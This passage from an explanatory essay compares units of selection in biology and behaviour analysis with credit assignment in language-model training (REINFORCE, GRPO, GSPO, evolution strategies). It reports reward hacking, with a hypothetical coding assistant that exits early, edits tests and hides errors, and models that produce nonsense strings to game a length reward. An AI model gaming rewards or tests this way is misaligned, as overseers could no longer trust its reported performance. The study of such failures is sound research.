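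Parameters depend on one another in a similar way. Suppose a network multiplies a signal by two parameters, u and v, in turn, and performs some act with probability sigmoid(uv). In one network u and v are both 0.5, and in another they are both −0.5. The product is 0.25 in each, so both networks perform the act 56% of the time. If each performs the act once and is updated with an advantage of 1 and a step size of 1, the probability rises to 63% in both. But the update moves both parameters from 0.5 to 0.72 in the first network and from −0.5 to −0.72 in the second. A network with u from one and v from the other would perform the act only 37% of the time.

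Whether a high value of u helps or hurts reward therefore depends on v. The gradient gives the right direction for a small step in each parameter, but this does not make either value the cause of the network's success. The record of parameter changes can also mislead when an update uses only one sampled attempt. If the assistant repairs a bug and adds a cheerful greeting, the update also changes parameters that affect only the greeting, because the greeting was part of the rewarded attempt.

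The parallel with genes is incomplete. The sickle gene's average combines people it helps with people it harms, but each parameter in the example has only one partner, so its gradient involves no average over partners. The gradient measures the causal effect on expected reward of slightly changing that parameter alone. That measurement remains meaningful despite Sober and Lewontin's objection, which counts against treating the gradient as a measure of what the parameter contributes in general, or as an explanation of why the rewarded attempts succeeded.

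### The gene's-eye reply

Kim Sterelny and Philip Kitcher defended the gene's-eye view in *The Return of the Gene* (1988). They proposed treating a body's other genes as part of each gene's environment. A sickle gene paired with a normal gene is then in a different environment from one paired with another sickle gene, and its effect is consistent within each environment. Biologists also routinely average over environments, and can give dark moths a single average fitness even if the moths live among both dark and pale trees.

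Sterelny and Kitcher were pluralists about the unit of selection. They held that one selection process can have several correct descriptions, that a description in terms of genes is always available, and that there is no further fact about which unit selection "really" targets.

Lloyd (2005), in *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, rejects the pluralists' claims that recognising gene-level selection dissolves the debate about units, that there are no interactors, and that gene-level causal accounts can be independent of accounts at other levels. In the sickle-cell case, for example, to sort the genes into the right environments, a biologist has to know that malaria and anaemia affect people depending on which pair of genes they have. The gene-level account then gives correct results, but it gets its causal information from an account of whole people.

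The gene's-eye reply works well for parameters, up to a point. While v is positive, raising u makes the act more likely, and v can count as part of u's environment. Gradient methods rely on this description because they calculate each parameter's change as if all the others stayed fixed, and an engineer choosing a step size needs it too. But the training program has to run the whole network and score whole attempts to calculate those changes, so the parameter-level account is not independent either.

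Pluralism seems right about the arithmetic, since an account in terms of attempts and one in terms of parameters describe the same update. But some claims about selection are false under every description. For example, reward does not select among rival policies within a single training run, because the run contains no rival policies.

### What reinforcement selects in animals

Psychologists who adopted Skinner's comparison also disagreed about the unit of selection. Suppose a hungry rat presses a lever while a light is on and then gets food. The food may strengthen that response, a class of responses that press the lever in different ways, or the light's control over pressing. Donahoe, Palmer and Burgos (1997) argued in *The S-R Issue* that reinforcement strengthens the environment's control over responding. ("S-R" stands for stimulus and response.) They derived this view from Skinner's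 own goal of explaining behaviour from moment to moment. The basic reason, given by Donahoe (2014) in *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event*, is that some stimulus always precedes the food, even if the experimenter presented none and cannot identify it.

*The unit of selection* (1997), the three researchers' reply to their commentators, narrowed the disagreement. Most of those involved accepted that experimenters can find orderly relations between responses and reinforcers without identifying any earlier stimulus, and that reinforcement usually brings responses under the control of stimuli. They still disagreed about whether this control is inescapable, even when nobody can manipulate the stimulus.

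The REINFORCE formula answers part of this question. The update changes the probability of an action in a particular situation, as the stimulus-control view predicts. How far the change spreads to other situations depends on the parameters they share.

Other behaviour analysts emphasise classes of responses. A 2021 paper, whose abstract is reproduced on the website Behaviorist Book Club, tested whether reinforcing a property of a response on one trial makes that property more likely on the next. The properties included the time between responses, the choice of key and the order of pecks on two keys. The paper found no robust evidence of this effect and concluded that reinforcers create classes of responses that common contingencies hold together. The negative result is not strong evidence against gradual strengthening, because a small change could be hard to detect on the next trial.

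The idea of a class is useful for language models because they seldom write a long program the same way twice, so training would achieve little if it made only one exact text more probable. In the account of animal learning, responses form a class because they have the same consequences. In a network, reinforcing one text can make another more probable because both depend on the same parameters, whether or not both would earn a reward. Even if only real repairs earn a reward, the class of programs that training makes more probable might include some that merely look like repairs.

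Behaviour analysts also disagree about how long a unit can be. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (2020) describes experiments in which pigeons and rats learned sequences of responses. It distinguishes integrated units, in which reinforcement is thought to act on the sequence as a whole, from chains, in which it affects each response separately. A sequence can therefore follow a predictable pattern without being a single unit. Two responses in a row can form a unit, but the results for longer sequences are inconsistent.

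One score for a whole attempt looks like reinforcement of an integrated unit, but REINFORCE treats the attempt as a chain. The log-probability of an attempt is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions:

log π(attempt) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The gradient is also a sum over actions, so each action has its own term, multiplied in the simplest case by the same advantage. Each term depends on the earlier actions, because they are part of the situation in which the action is taken. Trainers can instead score steps separately, so the unit that earns a score is partly a design choice.

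William Baum, a behaviour analyst, rejects separate responses as the basic unit. In *Rethinking Reinforcement* (2012), he calls the concept of reinforcement "at least incomplete and almost certainly incorrect". He starts instead from how animals divide their time among activities, and from longer-term correlations between those activities and events such as food. In *Behavior, Process, and Evolution in the Multiscale Molar Paradigm* (2026), he describes all behaviour as activities extended in time.

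Blocking seemed to favour such views. If an animal has already learned that a tone precedes food, it learns little about a light that is later presented with the tone before food, so closeness in time is not enough for learning. But Donahoe argues that momentary events can add up to produce the overall correlations, and that food reinforces only when it changes what the animal is doing. If the tone already makes the animal salivate, food makes little difference. The baseline in REINFORCE has a loosely similar effect and needs no unit longer than a single attempt, because an attempt that scores exactly what the policy usually scores produces no update.

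A related argument concerns the "strength" of a response. According to *On the “Strength” of Behavior* (2020), Palmer defends the idea as a way to predict future behaviour and to discuss behaviour that is currently absent. Critics think it adds nothing to a record of how the animal spends its time. The idea is less speculative for an artificial policy, because researchers can calculate the probability of an action the policy has never taken. This does not show that anything similar exists in a rat.

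Burgos, who wrote the 1997 papers with two co-authors, has since abandoned the selection view. In a footnote to *Selection by consequences, causality and essentialism* (2018), he writes that a neural-network model he and his colleagues had presented as selection by reinforcement did not need that idea. He still works on the model, which shows that a learning rule can be useful to someone who thinks reinforcement selects nothing. His change of mind does not refute the comparison with selection.

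### When parts become one unit

The unit of selection can also change in biology. In *Units and levels of selection*, Okasha (2009) describes the major evolutionary transitions, in which living things that could once survive and reproduce alone became parts of a larger whole. Single cells, for example, gave rise to many-celled organisms whose skin cells leave no descendants outside the body. During such a transition, selection can act on both the parts and the whole.

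Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Design for an Individual*, ask how parts have to interact for the whole to make a real difference to selection. Their answer is easier to see with a small program. Suppose the assistant writes two functions, and in each it may include a certain line of code. It includes the line in the first function with probability p and, independently, in the second with probability q. The effect of raising p depends on how the tests assign reward:

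| Rule for the reward | Expected reward | Effect of raising p |
|---|---|---|
| Half the reward for each line | (p + q)/2 | Always the same gain |
| Full reward only if both functions have the line | pq | A larger gain when q is higher, never a loss |
| Full reward only if exactly one function has the line | p + q − 2pq | A gain if q is below ½, a loss if it is above |

The last rule would apply if the line converted Celsius to Fahrenheit, since the program should do this exactly once. Under the half-reward rule, Watson and colleagues would call the whole program "explanatorily redundant", because each line's effect on the reward does not depend on the other. When both lines are necessary, the value of one depends on the other, but including a line never lowers the reward. The combination therefore affects how fast a choice spreads, but not which choice is favoured. Only the exactly-one rule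 makes the favoured choice depend on the combination. Watson and colleagues call this kind of interaction non-decomposable. They adopt this stricter test because a whole that only changes the speed of selection on its parts never changes which variant wins.

A language model writes the second function after the first, so it can make the second choice depend on the first. Suppose it starts by including the line in each function half the time, regardless of what the other contains, so that half of its programs pass. Reward then favours including the line in the second function only when the first lacks it. With exact gradient updates, the pass rate approaches 100%, but each function still contains the line in half of all programs. As with the sickle-cell gene at 10%, selection is visible only in the combinations, and a record of single actions would show no change.

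The parameters u and v interact in the same way, because raising u helps when v is positive and hurts when v is negative. By this test, the pair is a better candidate for a unit than either parameter alone, and a larger circuit might qualify for the same reason. But signals in a deep network pass through many layers, so parameters in one circuit probably also interact this way with parameters outside it. If applied strictly, the test could make the whole network a single unit. To treat a circuit as a unit, researchers would have to show that interactions inside it affect the reward much more than interactions across its boundary. Being a unit would then be a matter of degree, as Watson and colleagues say it is for biological individuals.

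Their account of how new individuals arise is less relevant to training. They want to explain how parts that reproduce independently come to serve a larger whole before selection can act on that whole. A network's parameters never reproduced independently, and the trainer scores whole attempts from the start. Watson and colleagues propose that evolutionary transitions are the equivalent of deep learning, but this is a hypothesis about evolution based on what is already known about networks.

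The test is most useful for dispositions. Watson and colleagues repeat the philosopher William Wimsatt's warning that heritable differences in success among wholes show only that the whole is a unit or consists of units. Suppose the coding assistant's attempts earn more reward when they exit the program early, edit the tests and hide errors. Training may have strengthened one general disposition to cheat or three separate habits. Researchers could suppress one habit at a time and measure how the others affect the reward. If each of the others still raises the reward by the same amount, three habits explain the result as well as one disposition does. If suppressing one habit makes another lower the reward, the habits work as a combination, but this would not show that a single disposition produces them.

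## Assigning credit to rules, neurons, tokens and whole answers

A coding assistant may write 2,000 tokens before a test program returns a single score. The training method must then use that score to change particular parts of the assistant. Engineers decide in advance whether to assign the score to each step, each component or the whole attempt. In terms of Lloyd's four questions, they choose the interactor, and the same rewards can produce quite different learners depending on this choice.

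*Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 1999) describes two general ways to solve this credit assignment problem. Suppose a robot earns a reward for reaching a certain spot in a room, and getting there depends on many earlier movements. Temporal-difference methods assign credit explicitly. They keep an estimate of future reward for each situation or decision and, after every step, adjust it towards the next estimate, so that over many attempts credit for the reward spreads back to the early movements. A simple evolutionary algorithm assigns credit implicitly. It scores whole policies, and a poor movement becomes rarer because the policies that include it have fewer offspring. This works only if some policies include the movement and others don't.

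### Single rules and whole rule sets

In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began building learners out of if-then rules, which he called classifiers. For a robot on a grid, one rule might be "if in column A, go right". A rule can also post an internal message that triggers other rules, so a reward may depend on a long chain of internal steps as well as on visible actions. Each rule has a strength, a number that estimates how useful the rule is. Strength helps determine which rule acts when several apply. It also serves as fitness when an evolutionary algorithm makes altered copies of strong rules and discards weak ones.

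In Holland's design, each member of the population is a single rule, and the whole population makes up the policy. In the alternative, each member is a complete set of rules, and these sets compete with each other. *Knowledge Representation in Learning Classifier Systems* (2015) traces the designs' usual names, Michigan and Pittsburgh, to the universities where they began. Holland worked at Michigan, and Smith and De Jong developed the other design at Pittsburgh.

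Suppose one rule opens an error log and another repairs the line listed in the log, so that neither is useful alone. In a Michigan system, the two rules compete for a limited number of places. If the reward goes only to the rule that acted last, the log-opening rule gets none and disappears, and the repair rule then stops working. In a Pittsburgh system, the two survive together because their set scores well, but a useless third rule in the same set also survives by hitchhiking.

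It is hard to say which design learns better. *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a fair comparison is less straightforward in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where the learner is told the right answers. Some systems mix the two designs. Moriarty and colleagues describe one, Samuel, which evolves whole rule sets but also keeps a strength for each rule. It uses them to settle conflicts between rules and decide which rules to mutate.

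### The bucket brigade

Holland addressed the problem of the log-opening rule with an accounting scheme. According to *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (2014), he introduced it in a 1980 revision of his first system and named it the bucket brigade, after the lines of people who pass water along to a fire. Rules that match the current situation make bids based on their strength. A winning rule transfers its bid to the rules that were active one step earlier, and the rules that are active when the reward arrives receive it.

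For example, suppose rules A, B and C always act in that order, C's action brings a reward of 100, and each rule bids a tenth of its strength. A's bid leaves the system because no rule acts before it. If all three start with a strength of 100, their strengths change as follows:

| After attempt | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
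| 3 | 100.9 | 125.2 | 343.9 |

The reward moves back one rule per attempt. Rule A never receives it directly, but by the third attempt A has gained a little strength because B now has more to pass back. All three strengths eventually approach 1,000, where each rule gives up 100 per attempt and receives 100. Moriarty and colleagues note that this closely resembles temporal-difference learning. One difference is that Holland's method passes credit to the rules that triggered the current one, while temporal-difference methods pass it to whatever came just before. They thought it unclear which was better.

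The scheme can also reward harmful rules. Holland let many rules act at once and share the reward. Suppose two rules are active when a reward of 100 arrives, so each gets 50. A third rule then evolves that is active at the same time but interferes, cutting the reward to 90. Each of the three now gets 30. If the third rule bid less than 30, it receives more than it bid and will have offspring, although the system earns less than before.

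### Payment rules in the Hayek system

The computer scientist Eric Baum designed a system called Hayek to prevent this. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) attributes the problem to unclear ownership. No single rule in Holland's system owns the reward, so any rule can profit by being active at the right time.

Hayek's population consists of small computer programs, each with a number called its wealth. At every step, each program works out what its actions would do to the current state of the world and estimates the value of the result. It bids that estimate, or its whole wealth if that is less. The highest bidder pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward. It also receives the winning bid at the next step. Its profit is therefore

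profit = reward collected + next winner's bid − own bid

Over a whole problem, the bids cancel in pairs, so the programs' total profit is the reward from the world minus the first bid. A program can't create money just by being present, and it can gain at another's expense only if the other overpays. Programs that keep overpaying eventually lose their wealth. The system deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital and lets rich programs produce mutated copies. The program that won the last step can keep control by outbidding the rest, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.

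Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The learner had to copy the first stack onto the second, moving one block at a time, and then declare that it had finished. It earned nothing for a partial copy. After about a week of training, Hayek's best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks in three colours. The other methods they tried, including genetic programming and temporal-difference learning with a neural network, solved stacks of eight blocks at most. Hayek's population had divided into about a thousand programs that stacked blocks, a few that removed wrong ones, and some that declared the job finished.

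In these runs, however, the researchers had given the programs a function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, Hayek solved problems of about 50 blocks. Its advantage may also come partly from letting a single program make tens of moves before the next auction, since progress is much easier to recognise after a useful series of moves than after one.

The control runs bear more directly on the payment rules. When Baum and Durdanovic let programs create money, the system learned to exploit the loophole instead of solving problems. In another test, they changed only the auction, making the chance of winning proportional to the bid, as some classifier systems do. Those runs never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. They attribute the failure to weakened property rights, since an owner could no longer be sure of keeping control by outbidding the rest.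 But the change also makes the system act on lower bids more often, which might by itself ruin a solution that takes hundreds of steps.

### Learning and evolution for sequences of actions

Holland believed that learning and evolution were similar processes, one working on sequences of actions and the other on sequences of genes. Their mathematics seemed not to match, because a learner changes the probability of an action given the situation, while evolution changes how common a sequence is in the whole population. Westerdale (2024) argues in *Learning Resembles Evolution even when using Temporal Difference* that the two agree once the value of a step includes the payoffs that came before it.

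His learner moves between a finite number of states, each with a fixed payoff. He measures every payoff relative to the long-run average. The total value of a sequence of steps, υ, is the sum of the payoffs during it, the payoffs expected after it, and the payoffs that typically came before it. Ordinary learning methods ignore the earlier payoffs, because two actions available in the same state have the same past. But the past affects how common a sequence becomes. If the paths that lead to a state earn a lot, the learner will take them more often and so reach that state more often. Westerdale's theorem is that if the learner's choices in every state follow the replicator equation, the frequency φ of any sequence changes as

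dφ/dt = Kφυ

where K is the learning rate. This is the replicator equation again, with total value as fitness.

The equation holds for sequences of any length, including a single step. A short sequence's total value is the average over the longer sequences that contain it, so analyses at different lengths agree. The theorem therefore gives no reason to treat one length as the true unit of selection. It does not cover the ordinary softmax gradient.

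The match requires the learner to know the value of every state and to adjust every choice separately, which Westerdale says no brain or machine is big enough to do. Real learners group states together, which biases their estimates. Suppose a bucket-brigade learner has one rule for making a good repair, another for making a bad one, and a third that runs the tests after either. The tests bring a reward of 10 after a good repair and 0 after a bad one. If the two repairs are equally common, the testing rule receives 5 on average. Because it stores only one value, it passes credit back to both repair rules at the same rate, and the good repair gains no advantage.

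Westerdale calls the bad repair in such a case a freeloader. The sequence containing it spreads as if it had earned 5, and it takes that credit from sequences that did better. He shows that when estimates are biased, a learner's average payoff can even fall as it learns. Hayek's design offers some protection, because a program that runs the tests can inspect the repair and bid less if it can tell that the repair is bad. Westerdale notes that policy-gradient methods avoid this bias by using the rewards that actually follow, but they are much noisier.

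### Evolving neurons instead of networks

The unit can also be a single neuron, one of the simple elements that make up a network. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution*, Moriarty and Miikkulainen (1996) evolved neurons with a method called SANE. Each member of the population specifies one neuron's connections and their weights. SANE combines neurons into a network, tests the network on the task, and uses the result to score those neurons.

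The task was the inverted pendulum, in which a controller has to keep a pole balanced. SANE found effective networks 9 to 16 times faster than the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, an early temporal-difference learner. It was twice as fast as Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and GENITOR, which evolves whole networks. The speed comparisons in a conference version, *Efficient Learning from Delayed Rewards Through Symbiotic Evolution*, refer to computer time. SANE's networks handled new situations as well as the other methods' networks did.

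Moriarty and Miikkulainen attribute the speed to cooperation and specialisation. When whole networks compete, copies of one good network can take over the population and leave little variety. This is less likely with neurons that need partners. If one kind of neuron became very common, many networks would consist mostly of duplicates and do badly, so selection would favour other kinds. GENITOR is the most informative comparison because it also uses evolution, but the two methods differ in more than the unit they score, so a twofold advantage on one balancing task is modest evidence that neurons are the better unit.

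Scoring neurons this way raises the same problem as the sickle-cell gene. A neuron's score is an average over its partners, so one that is excellent with a particular partner and useless with the rest may get a mediocre score. Moriarty and colleagues describe a later version of SANE that adds a second population of "blueprints". Each blueprint lists neurons to combine into a network and gets that network's score. A neuron's score now depends on the best networks it belongs to. This version selects at two levels because neither level alone gave both useful parts and useful combinations.

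### Neurons that share one reward

Neurons trained by REINFORCE can all receive the same reward without competing for it. If each neuron fires or stays silent at random, with a probability that depends on its own parameters, the log-probability of a firing pattern is a sum with one term per neuron, just as the log-probability of an attempt is a sum over its actions. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of that sum by the reward, so on average each neuron's parameters follow their own part of the gradient of the network's expected reward, and all the neurons move to increase the same total.

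The harmful rule from Holland's system shows the difference. Suppose a neuron fires half the time, and firing cuts the reward from 1 to 0.9. With no baseline and a step size of 1, its preference for firing changes by

+0.5 × 0.9 = +0.45 when it fires

−0.5 × 1.0 = −0.50 when it stays silent

The two cases are equally likely, so the average change is −0.025 and the neuron learns to stay silent. A bucket brigade that split the reward among active rules would have given the neuron a share for firing. REINFORCE also makes silence more likely when reward follows silence, so the average change depends only on the difference between the rewards for firing and for silence. A neuron with no effect on the reward gets changes of +0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero.

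Any competition here is between firing and silence within each neuron. One neuron's gain doesn't reduce another's, because they aren't dividing a fixed reward or a fixed number of places. But small steps up the gradient can still lead to an arrangement that no small change improves, even though a very different one would earn more reward.

The averages also take many attempts to show. In the example, single updates are about 19 times as large as the average change, so it takes around 360 attempts for the trend to match the noise. A baseline of 0.95 would remove the noise completely by making every update −0.025, but only because nothing else affects the reward. In a network with thousands of such neurons, each neuron's updates also depend on what all the others happened to do.

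Language models avoid most of this noise inside the network. Their neurons usually don't fire at random, so the training program can calculate exactly how each parameter affected the probability of every token in a given text. Only the choice of tokens is random, and it remains uncertain which of those choices led to the reward.

### Tokens and whole answers

As *LambdaPO* (2026) explains, GRPO gives every token (word-piece) the advantage of the whole answer. A pointless remark in a correct answer therefore gets as much credit as the decisive step. If answers with and without the remark do equally well, this credit tends to cancel out over many answers, as it does for the neuron that has no effect.

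In 2025 researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team proposed moving another part of the calculation from tokens to whole answers. Trainers usually generate a large batch of answers and then update the model several times on parts of it. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated policy. To correct for this, GRPO weights each token by an importance ratio, which compares its probability under the current policy with its probability under the old one:

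wₜ = π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) / π_old(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and y₍<ₜ₎ is the text before it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace these ratios with one for the whole answer, the geometric mean over its T tokens:

s = (w₁ × w₂ × … × w_T)^(1/T)

Leaving out clipping, an answer with advantage A contributes the following to each method's gradient:

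GRPO: A × (1/T) Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

GSPO: A × (1/T) Σₜ s ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Suppose a rewarded answer has three tokens with ratios of 2, 1 and 0.5. GRPO weights each token by its ratio, but with the clipping range that Zheng and colleagues used, it would drop the first token because its probability has already risen too far. GSPO gives all three tokens a weight of 1, the geometric mean of their ratios, and keeps or drops the answer as a whole.

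"Group Sequence Policy Optimization" argues that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. Importance weights are meant to work by averaging over many samples, but each position in an answer has only one sampled token. According to the paper, the weights therefore mostly add noise, which builds up in long answers and can make training collapse. The strongest part of the argument is that the reward depends on every token, while wₜ reflects a change in only one. The exact correction, however, would be the full product of the token ratios, and GSPO takes the nth root of that product, where n is the number of tokens in the answer. If a 1,000-token answer has become about 49% more probable, its exact weight is 1.49, but GSPO gives it a weight of 1.0004, which was the clipping limit for rewarded answers.

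Zheng and colleagues tested both methods on a model based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. After a single update, about 10% of the experts it used for the same answer had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate wildly. GRPO did not train properly unless the researchers made the model reuse its earlier choice of experts. GSPO trained stably without this fix. With the same amount of computation, it also scored higher than GRPO with the fix on tests of mathematics and programming, even though clipping removed about a hundred times as many tokens from its updates. The comparison comes from GSPO's inventors and uses one model, so it supports their claim about stability in this kind of network more than a general rule about units.

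*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), by another team, soon questioned this explanation. It compared GSPO with and without the answer-level weights on the same type of model, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. The paper suggests, on evidence it calls preliminary, that GSPO works because it clips whole answers, not because it weights them correctly. Removing the weights would make little difference if they were as close to 1 as in the 1,000-token example. Clipping whole answers still treats the answer as the unit, so the finding changes the reason for preferring the larger unit more than it weakens the preference.

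GSPO is still used. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of language-model agents that learn in several stages, used it throughout and repeated the argument about matching units. Other papers from 2026 argue for a unit smaller than the whole answer. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a single ratio obscures the credit due to individual tokens, and that tight clipping may slow learning. The first objection seems misdirected, because GRPO's ratios measure how far a token's probability has moved, not whether the token helped. Both methods lose that information earlier, when they give every token in an answer the same advantage.

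*HISPO* (2026) objects that GSPO treats a whole chain of reasoning as one unit, and proposes dividing the chain into segments. Zheng and colleagues had already described a variant of GSPO that keeps the answer-level ratio and allows a separate advantage for each token, but someone still has to supply those advantages. If a grader scores each step of a proof by how rigorous it looks, training will strengthen steps that look rigorous, including those that add nothing to the proof.

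## Selection among whole models

Selection acts on attempts in an ordinary training run, but the interactor can also be a whole model. Some methods make many slightly different copies of a model, score each copy and use the scores to build the next model. Companies also select among finished models when they keep some in service and retire others.

### Evolution strategies step by step

An evolution strategy starts each round with one network, whose parameters form a long list θ. The program makes N copies and adds random noise to every parameter of every copy. Copy i has the parameters θ + σεᵢ, where εᵢ is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and σ sets the size of the noise. The program runs each copy on the task and records its reward, Rᵢ. It then moves the original parameters towards the noise of copies that did well and away from the noise of copies that did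 badly:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here α is the step size, and Zᵢ is copy i's score relative to the group, calculated as in GRPO. The program then discards the copies and starts again from the new θ. It doesn't use backpropagation, which saves a lot of memory.

Even so, the average update approximates a gradient. Suppose a network's reward rises by 2 for each unit of its first parameter and does not depend on its second. Four copies have their parameters shifted by σ = 0.1 times the noise vectors (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two copies score 0.2 above the original and the last two score 0.2 below it. Multiplying each copy's reward by its noise, averaging over the copies and dividing by σ gives 2 for the first parameter and 0 for the second, which is the gradient.

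The same reasoning works for any smooth reward if the noise is small. Let g be the gradient, so that a copy's reward is roughly R(θ) + σ(ε · g). Multiplying by ε and averaging removes R(θ), because the noise averages zero. What remains is

E[R(θ + σε) ε] / σ ≈ E[ε (ε · g)] = g

The last step holds because the components of the noise are independent and each has an average square of 1. With a finite number of copies, R(θ) does not cancel completely, but *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) shows that the leftover error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of copies. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) write the gradient in the same form as REINFORCE, with a whole set of parameters in place of an action.

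If the program in the example had drawn only the copies with noise (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the calculation would have given 2 for both parameters. The second parameter has no effect, but it would have moved because the better copy happened to have a higher value of it. This is hitchhiking in the biological sense, since the copies differed in both parameters.

An evolution strategy still differs from breeding because no copy survives the round. All the copies contribute to one successor, the bad ones by pushing it away from their own noise. A genetic algorithm is closer to Lewontin's picture. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used one for comparison, with a population of 12,501 networks, of which only the best 5% survived each generation.

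### Why a cloud of copies favours tolerant parameters

When the noise is larger, an evolution strategy climbs the average reward of the cloud of copies around θ rather than the reward of the model at θ, and the two can have different peaks. Suppose a parameter can settle on either of two peaks. At distance x from the top, the reward is 1 − 50x² on one peak and 0.9 − x² on the other. With σ = 0.1, x² averages 0.01 over a cloud centred on either peak. The average reward is therefore 0.5 on the higher, narrower peak and 0.89 on the lower, broader one.

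In general, the cloud's average reward is about R(θ) plus σ²/2 times the sum of the reward's curvatures in all directions. Curvature is negative at a peak and more negative at a sharp one, so sharpness lowers the average reward. The strategy can't avoid this loss, because σ is fixed and the copies can't become more alike.

Lehman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on simple landscapes with two parameters. One had a ring of high reward around a hole with no reward. With large noise, the evolution strategy put θ in the middle of the hole, where the model itself received no reward but most of its copies landed on the ring. Another landscape had a ridge that steadily narrowed as the reward rose. The strategy stopped partway along the ridge, while ordinary gradient ascent followed it to the end.

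Researchers trained networks of about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method. When they added noise to the parameters of ten networks from each method, those trained with the evolution strategy kept significantly more of their reward. TRPO's networks also tolerated noise better than the genetic algorithm's, although TRPO never perturbs parameters, so tolerance doesn't come only from scoring many perturbed copies of a network, as the evolution strategy does. Biologists have seen a similar effect in simulated organisms, where high mutation rates favour types whose mutants still function over types that reproduce faster but are harmed more by mutation.

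A model that tolerates random changes to its weights may not tolerate other disturbances. For example, it might still fail when a user words a request strangely. Lehman and colleagues speculate that tolerance of one might come with tolerance of the other, but they did not test this.

### Evolution strategies on language models

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) revived the method for deep networks, and it performed about as well as reinforcement learning on control tasks and games. Those networks had at most a few million parameters. Researchers generally assumed that searching with random noise would not work for networks with billions of parameters.

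Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, tested evolution strategies on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per round. The task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Each copy always wrote its most probable answer, so any difference in score came from the parameters. Accuracy rose by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, an older policy-gradient method. Evolution strategies raised the smallest model's accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, while GRPO got it no higher than 0.5%. The model succeeded so rarely that GRPO had little to reinforce, but changing the parameters directly may produce copies that succeed more often.

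*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) largely failed to reproduce the evolution strategy's advantage over GRPO. It used the same evolution strategy with a different implementation of GRPO, and GRPO won seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. On Countdown with Llama 3.2 1B, the evolution strategy scored about the same in both papers (16.8% and 15.2%), but GRPO's score rose from at most 14.5% in the original paper to 37.6%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from about 15% to 56%. The papers may have measured accuracy differently, but much of the original gap probably came from a weak GRPO baseline.

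Sarkar and colleagues made training with this method about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. Normally, each copy needs its own noise for every entry of every weight matrix, which is 16 million numbers for a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix. Their version, EGGROLL, makes the noise by multiplying two thin matrices, which in the thinnest case takes only 8,000 numbers. Each copy's noise then has a very restricted form, but summing over many copies removes that restriction. They report that EGGROLL is competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. They also trained a small language model from scratch with populations of up to 1,048,576.

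### Reward hacking and forgetting

Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one, so if the question asked for a primary colour, any three characters would score as well as "Red". Models trained with GRPO sometimes exploited this by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, unless a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Models trained with the evolution strategy had no such penalty and never hacked the reward in the reported runs.

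They offer two explanations. GRPO samples every token at random, which gives it many chances to find a hack. An evolution strategy also needs the whole cloud to score well, and they suspect that models with weights close to those of a hacking model seldom do. The second explanation fits the two-peaks example, but scoring the whole cloud protects only against hacks that small weight changes would disrupt. A coding assistant that makes programs exit before any test can fail might still do so after such changes, and a cloud of such copies would earn a high average reward. Qiu and colleagues tested one simple loophole with four runs per setting, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence for their broader account of why the two methods behave differently.

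The evolution strategy may do more damage than GRPO to abilities that the reward doesn't measure. When Abdi and colleagues used it to train a model on Countdown, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but the score on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of everyday reasoning, kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the decline to the size of the parameter changes, which were about a thousand times larger with the evolution strategy.

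Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why the changes are so large. Most directions in a large network's parameter space have almost no effect on the reward. In those directions, the scores carry no information about the noise, so the updates form a random walk. After T rounds with d parameters, the squared distance from the starting point should average

α²Td/N

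In the experiment, α was 0.00075, T was 100, d was about 4 billion and N was 30, which gives a predicted distance of about 87. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. GRPO moved the same model a distance of 1.0 and reached about the same accuracy.

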